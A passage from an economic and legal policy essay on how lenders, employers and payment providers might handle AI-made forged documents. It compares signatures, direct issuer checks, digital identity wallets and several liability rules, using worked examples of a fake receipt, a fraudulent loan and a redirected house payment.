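To sign a statement digitally, a bank uses software to calculate a short code from the file's contents and lock the code with a secret key. Anyone can use the bank's published key to confirm that the code came from the bank and still matches the file. The lender must also know that the published key belongs to the bank, so it relies on a certificate from a company that has checked this. Under the EU's eIDAS rules, that company can be liable if it checked carelessly.

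Printing or photographing a digitally signed file normally destroys the signature. France has a partial remedy called 2D-Doc, a barcode that contains a document's main details and a signature. French tax notices carry it, so a landlord can scan the barcode, even on a photocopy, and compare the printed figures with those the tax office signed.

Electronic signatures can replace paper in other transactions. Since August 2025 the English land registry has been ready to accept property deeds with a qualified electronic signature. The signer must first pass an identity check that includes facial recognition. The deed then needs no witness, and any later change to it can be detected. Nationwide was the first lender to submit a mortgage signed this way.

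A signature shows who signed a document, not whether the signer told the truth. This matters more for payslips than for bank statements, because there are few banks and a lender can keep a list of their keys. A forger can set up a company, obtain a valid key and sign as many false payslips as he likes, so the lender would also need to know whether the employer was real.

### Asking the issuer directly

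A lender can avoid documents by getting the information from whoever holds the record. In Britain, open banking lets customers authorise their bank to send their transactions directly to another company. In 2017 the competition authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to build the system at their own expense. More than 15 million people and businesses were using it by 2025. A lender that gets an applicant's transactions this way doesn't rely on a statement that the applicant could forge. Britain thus made issuers pay for better proof, although it did so to increase competition, not to prevent forgery.

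The tax office could do the same for payslips. British employers report each employee's pay to it on or before payday, so the state holds a better record of wages than any payslip. If workers could authorise the tax office to send that record to a lender, forging a payslip would achieve little. American lenders can already obtain a borrower's tax records with the borrower's permission, for a small fee. An employer could still report invented wages, but it would then owe tax on them, which would cost far more than generating a fake payslip. Such records are less useful for self-employed people, whose reported income may be many months old.

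Australia's Document Verification Service applies the same idea to identity papers. A business enters the details from a passport, driving licence or similar document, and the service reports whether they match the issuing authority's records. Businesses pay a fee for checks. In 2022 about 2,700 public and private organisations used the service more than 140 million times. It rejects even a convincing fake if the number is invented, but a fake with a real person's stolen details can pass. That risk became obvious in 2022, when hackers took customers' identity data from the telecoms company Optus. The government then created a register that can block checks on exposed documents. The service does not check payslips or bank statements.

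### Digital identity wallets

The EU's digital identity wallet is an app that will hold signed copies of official documents, such as an identity card or driving licence. Each member state must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by RIA, Estonia's state information authority. Most will be late. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part in an EU test event with working wallet apps, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. RIA judged in May 2026 that three countries were ahead of the rest, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that the other 24 would miss the deadline.

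In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would have its EU digital identity wallet ready on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

Banks and some other large businesses that must verify their customers securely online will have to accept the wallets a year after the original deadline, but landlords and small firms will not have to accept them. A wallet helps a lender only with documents that issuers have agreed to put in it. It can prove an applicant's identity, but it cannot prove her income until her bank, employer or tax office supplies a signed record. The test report quoted by Biometric Update similarly attributes a wallet's value to services and signed records.

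In September 2025 the British government announced a free digital ID that people would need by 2029 to prove their right to work. After a petition against it gathered nearly three million signatures, ministers dropped the compulsory element in January 2026 but still aimed to make the checks digital. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, provisionally put the cost at £1.8 billion over three years, which the government disputed. A separate 2025 law allows public bodies to share a person's records with registered verification firms at that person's request. That could give lenders a useful service without a new national ID.

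### Privacy and people without digital proof

Direct checks create a record of who is dealing with whom. A bank that confirms a customer's statement learns that she is applying for a mortgage from a competitor, and a government that runs a central service could learn which landlords and employers she has approached. Signed documents avoid this, because the lender can check the signature without contacting the issuer. But if she shows the same signature to two lenders, they can compare records and recognise her. Issuing many single-use copies, each with its own signature, would prevent that. EU law requires the wallet to be designed so that issuers cannot track how people use their documents. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) discusses whether 27 national systems can achieve this in practice.

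When proof is easy to provide, businesses may also ask for more of it. A landlord who once accepted three payslips might demand a year of bank transactions, which could reveal an applicant's medical appointments or religious donations. A wallet could confirm only that her income exceeds a certain amount, but landlords have little reason to accept less information.

Better proof for most people can also harm those who lack it. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of residents of England and Wales had no passport, and some people have no smartphone. Suppose that 95% of the 9,900 honest applicants in the loan example can supply digital proof, and that none of the 100 forgers can. The applicants without digital proof would be 495 honest people and 100 forgers, so each would have a 16.8% chance of being a forger, up from 1% when everybody used ordinary documents. The lender in that example refused anyone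 with more than a 3.8% chance of being a forger, so it would now refuse all 495 honest people, whom it accepted before the new system existed.

The duty to accept other proof would prevent most of this harm, and the £10 enquiry to the issuer would still pay for itself in this group. People whose employer or bank does not respond would need other help, perhaps from a public office that could examine their papers in person.

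### Public money and private benefit

Britain's digital ID would cost about £600 million a year according to the official forecast, three times the £200 million of losses assumed in the levy example. Preventing document forgery alone could not justify that cost, so the scheme would also need to bring other benefits, such as simpler access to public services.

A narrower checking service would be much cheaper, and the businesses that rely on it could pay. Suppose it answered 100 million enquiries a year at a total cost of £20 million, or 20p each. A lender that checked three documents for each of its 10,000 applicants would pay £6,000. If the service exposed 90% of the forgeries, as signed statements did in the earlier example, it would save the lender £450,000. The lender would therefore be willing to pay the fee, so taxpayers have no reason to cover it.

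Public money is easier to justify for the initial construction, because every lender would prefer to wait for the others to pay for it. It is also easier to justify for people who have no digital proof, since a lender that earns £200 from each loan will not spend much to check whether they are honest.

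## Three forgeries under each rule

A rule that protects someone who loses £60,000 may do nothing for someone who loses $100. Three invented cases, all set in England, show how much the result depends on the kind of forgery:

- An employee uses an AI tool to make a $100 restaurant receipt, and the employer reimburses it.
- A forger borrows £12,000 with an AI-made bank statement and passport in the name of Ms Reed, who knows nothing about it. The lender then pursues her for the debt.
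- A man buying a house receives a forged letter from his solicitor with new bank details, and sends £60,000 by Faster Payments to a fraudster's British account.

The table shows who would most likely end up paying if nobody can recover the money from the forger. It treats foreign rules as if England had adopted them, and converts $100 to about £75.

| Rule | $100 receipt | £12,000 loan | £60,000 payment | What the payer would do next | Cost of handling a claim |
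|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Employer | Lender | House buyer | Ask the source for proof, or refuse more people | None, unless the victim sues the forger |
| Liability for firms that check | Employer | Verification firm if it was careless, up to its cap | House buyer | Flag more genuine documents | About £4,500 in legal costs for the loan |
| Mandatory refunds (Britain) | Employer | Lender | Two payment providers, half each | Hold and question more payments | £45 to £70 |
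| Split liability (EU, Singapore, Australia) | Employer | Lender | House buyer, unless a bank or platform failed in a duty | Carry out the listed duties and keep proof | £680 if the dispute reaches an ombudsman |
| Negligence claim against the developer | Employer | Lender, unless a court recognises a new duty | House buyer, unless a court recognises a new duty | Block more requests, if developers started losing cases | Court fees of £62, £1,219 or £4,334, plus lawyers |
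| Product liability | Employer | Lender | House buyer | Nothing new, because the developer owes nothing | The same court fees |
| State fund for people whose names forgers use | Employer | Lender, but the fund pays Ms Reed £300 | House buyer | Recover the £300 from the lender | £100, as assumed earlier |

Product liability does not change who bears the £72,075 at stake. It could help only Ms Reed, and only if the dispute caused her a medically recognised illness.

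### What a claim costs

Court is the most expensive route. A claimant pays one fee to start a claim and another for the hearing, which together total £62 for the receipt, £1,219 for the loan and £4,334 for the house buyer's payment at the rates in *Civil court fees (EX50)* (2025). A winner can normally recover the fees, but only if the loser has money. Between April and June 2026, the median wait for a trial was 41 weeks for small claims and about 56 weeks for larger ones, according to Law Gazette (2026).

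Lawyers usually cost more than the court. In most medium-sized claims, English rules fix how much of the winner's legal bill the loser must pay. Carter Burnett's *Fixed Costs Handout* (2023) lists professional negligence in the most complex band. If a verification firm agreed to repay the whole £12,000 before the lender started proceedings, it would also owe £4,484 in legal costs at the rates in DAC Beachcroft's *Amount of Fixed Costs in the Fast Track*. For a £60,000 claim, the loser would owe between £3,452 and £14,401 for the work up to the defence alone, under the same law firm's *Amount of Fixed Costs in the Intermediate Track*.

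Complaining to an ombudsman is cheaper, and free for the customer. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026) sets a charge of £680 per case for the financial firm, after a free allowance worth £2,000. The firm normally pays whether it wins or loses.

The refund scheme is the cheapest way of handling claims. Frontier Economics estimates that it costs payment providers an extra £13m to £14m a year in administration and reporting. The Payment Systems Regulator counted about 438,300 claims in 18 months, or 292,000 a year. The extra cost is therefore about £45 per claim, or up to £70 if only claims that qualified for a refund are counted. These costs exclude what providers already spent on claims before the rule began.

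The cost could probably fall further. Providers told Frontier Economics that they had no single system for exchanging claims, so they handle them on different platforms and by email. Most providers face only one or two ombudsman complaints per 100 claims, which adds about £7 to £14 to the average cost per claim.

### Why the employer always pays for the receipt

The employer bears the $100 under all seven rules. Suing anyone would mean paying £62 in fees to recover about £75, and waiting most of a year for a trial.

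O'Bannon (2026), in *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts*, reports that employees are making fake receipts with AI tools their employers pay for. Unlike a lender, such an employer may be able to find the request in its own account records and prove which model made the forgery. That is one of the hardest steps in a negligence claim, but the sum at stake is too small for the proof to be useful.

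Careful checking isn't worthwhile either. If one receipt in a hundred is fake, which is about the share that SAP Concur flagged, the average loss is 75p per receipt. Two minutes of a manager's time costs more than that. Employers will therefore tend to use cheap software or stop relying on receipts. If staff pay with a company card, for example, the bank's record shows where they spent the money, though not whether the dinner was for work.

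### Why moving the loan loss does not help Ms Reed

The forged loan costs the lender £12,000 and leaves Ms Reed with demands for money and a damaged credit record. Most rules in the table concern only the £12,000. If the verification firm repaid the lender in full, Ms Reed would still have to clear her name.

British rules already favour her on paper. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, requires them to stop collecting a debt while they investigate a plausible dispute. The FCA's *CONC 7.14 Settlements, disputed and deadlocked debt* (2014) requires the lender to prove that it has the right borrower, and *CONC 7.5 Pursuing and recovering repayments* bars it from pursuing anyone it believes might not be the borrower. But the investigation need only be "timely", with no fixed deadline.

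The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955968* concerns a £10,000 Santander loan that someone took out in 2025 in the name of a Mr S. Santander paid the money into a relative's account without taking reasonable steps to verify the applicant. It accepted that the evidence pointed to the relative, but still held Mr S liable because the two might have been working together. The ombudsman ruled that Santander had to prove they were, and ordered it to cancel his debt, correct his credit file and pay him £300.

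Compensation depends on the lender's mistakes more than on the harm. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4358274*, Santander approved a loan without asking for the proof of identity its own process required. It kept writing to the man named on the loan for months after he reported the fraud, and paid him £250. Dobson (2024), in *DRN-4566003*, awarded nothing to a man who had trouble getting a mortgage because of a fraudulent loan, since the lender had done nothing wrong.

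These sums give lenders little reason to hurry. If Ms Reed complained and won, the lender would pay the £680 charge and perhaps £300 in compensation. A lender willing to ignore the rules would still expect to gain by pursuing her if it thought the chance of her paying the £12,000 was more than about 8%.

### How the refund rule changes the house buyer's position

The house buyer would probably recover nothing under six of the seven rules. Under the British refund rule, he would get back at least £59,900 unless he was grossly negligent. He may have to wait, because large claims take longer. According to Frontier Economics, providers closed 78% of claims within five business days in the rule's first year, but those claims made up only 60% of the money.

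A claim against an AI developer would be especially weak here. The forged letter is a few paragraphs under a copied letterhead, which a forger could have produced with a word processor. Even if the developer owed the buyer a duty of care, the buyer would struggle to show that a safeguard would have prevented the loss. He might have a better claim against the real solicitor if the forger learned about the purchase by breaking into the solicitor's carelessly protected email account.

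The providers' response affects other house buyers. Suppose one in 1,000 payments of this kind goes to a fraudster. Each provider's share of the loss is about £30,000, or £30 per payment on average, so a £10 phone call to each customer is worthwhile if it usually exposes the fraud. These calls would delay 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one.

Something like this is already happening. One provider told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and another worried that delays could disrupt property transactions. Providers supplied no comparable figures on how many genuine payments they hold, so nobody knows how large this cost is. The cost would fall if providers improved their detection or rang customers within minutes.

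### A combined rule for the forged loan

No single rule deals well with the loan, but parts of several could work together. The combination below uses the refund scheme's deadlines and the cheque-law principle that a party should pay for the harm its own failure caused.

**The lender bears the loss first.** It decides whether to lend and can ask the issuing bank whether the statement is genuine. If one applicant in a hundred is a forger, the loss averages £120 per application, so a £10 enquiry is worthwhile for a lender that bears it.

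**Ms Reed gets a quick remedy.** Within five business days of receiving her report and proof of identity, the lender must stop collection and hide the loan from her credit file. It has until the 35th business day to prove that she took the loan. If it can't, it must delete the record and pay her £300, whether or not it was careless, plus £100 for each week it is late. She can claim more if the lender skipped a check and she can prove a larger loss, such as a worse mortgage rate.

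**The lender can recover from a verification firm that skipped an agreed step.** The contract lists the steps, and the firm logs each one. Suppose the firm agreed to run an automatic check of the passport's security features, but its log shows it did not. If that check detects 70% of forged passports, the firm owes 70% of the lender's £12,300 loss, or £8,610. The lender bears the other £3,690. A firm that completed every step owes nothing, even if it missed the forgery.

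**The developer pays only if it broke a duty to mark its output or keep records.** The EU and California already require marks, while the duty to keep records for tracing forgeries would be new. In the earlier example, half the marks survived until the document reached the lender, and the lender checked half its files for them. A mark would therefore have given the lender a one-in-four chance of spotting the fake, so a developer that left it out would owe a quarter of the loss, or about £3,000.

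Charging verification firms only for skipped steps gives them no reason to flag honest applicants, because a firm that has done the work owes nothing. The log also makes disputes cheaper. An £8,610 claim would normally go to the small claims track, a simpler procedure in which each side pays its own lawyers, and the court fees would be £801.

The £300 payment to Ms Reed would hardly affect other applicants. If the lender earns £480 on a £12,000 loan to an honest borrower, it refuses anyone with more than a 3.85% chance of being a forger. The extra £300 lowers that threshold to 3.76%. The lender would refuse too many honest people either way, so the duty to accept other proof would still be needed.

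Charging the developer is the hardest part. If the developer adds no marks and keeps no records, nobody can link the statement to it. A regulator would have to find the breach by testing the developer's tools, then make a rough estimate of the losses and charge the developer for many forgeries at once.

### Objections from those who would pay

The lender's strongest objection is that a quick remedy encourages borrowers to deny loans they really took. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5930349* concerns an £18,000 loan from Zopa that a Mr P reported as identity theft. Zopa had paid the money into Mr P's own account, from which it went to a close relative, and said he had confirmed the loan by phone. The ombudsman provisionally rejected his complaint. Under the combined rule, Mr P's debt would disappear from his credit file for up to seven weeks, and a dishonest borrower could use that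 time to borrow elsewhere.

That cost seems acceptable. Zopa's records would probably have satisfied the rule, and Santander lost its case because it had no comparable evidence. Lenders can protect themselves by speaking to applicants and paying loans only into accounts they have confirmed are the applicants' own. A forger who has opened an account in Ms Reed's name could still defeat the second precaution.

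A verification firm would object that its liability is out of proportion to its fee. If it earns £2 per application and accidentally skips a step in 1% of files, and 1% of applicants are forgers, it would owe an average of 86p per application. It would have to raise its price by nearly half or promise fewer steps. The higher price is fair because the lender gets the increase back on average. The risk that firms promise fewer steps is more serious. A large lender that bears most of the loss can insist on the useful steps, but a small one may have to accept whatever the firm offers, so regulators might need to set a minimum list of steps.

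The best objection to the developers' duties concerns privacy, because developers would have to keep records of images made by millions of honest people to help trace a few forged statements. They could store a short digital fingerprint of each image instead, but the fingerprint might not match after someone edits or photographs the document. If tests show that records rarely help trace forgeries, lawmakers should drop the record-keeping duty and keep only the requirement to mark images.

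The state would pay nothing towards the £12,000, but it would have to supervise the system. It would object that taxpayers were paying to protect lenders' profits. Fees can cover much of the cost. The financial industry already funds the ombudsman through case charges and a levy, set at £86 million for 2026/27, and lenders could pay for each passport or tax record they check. Testing developers' tools would benefit every lender, so the levy on developers discussed earlier could pay for it.
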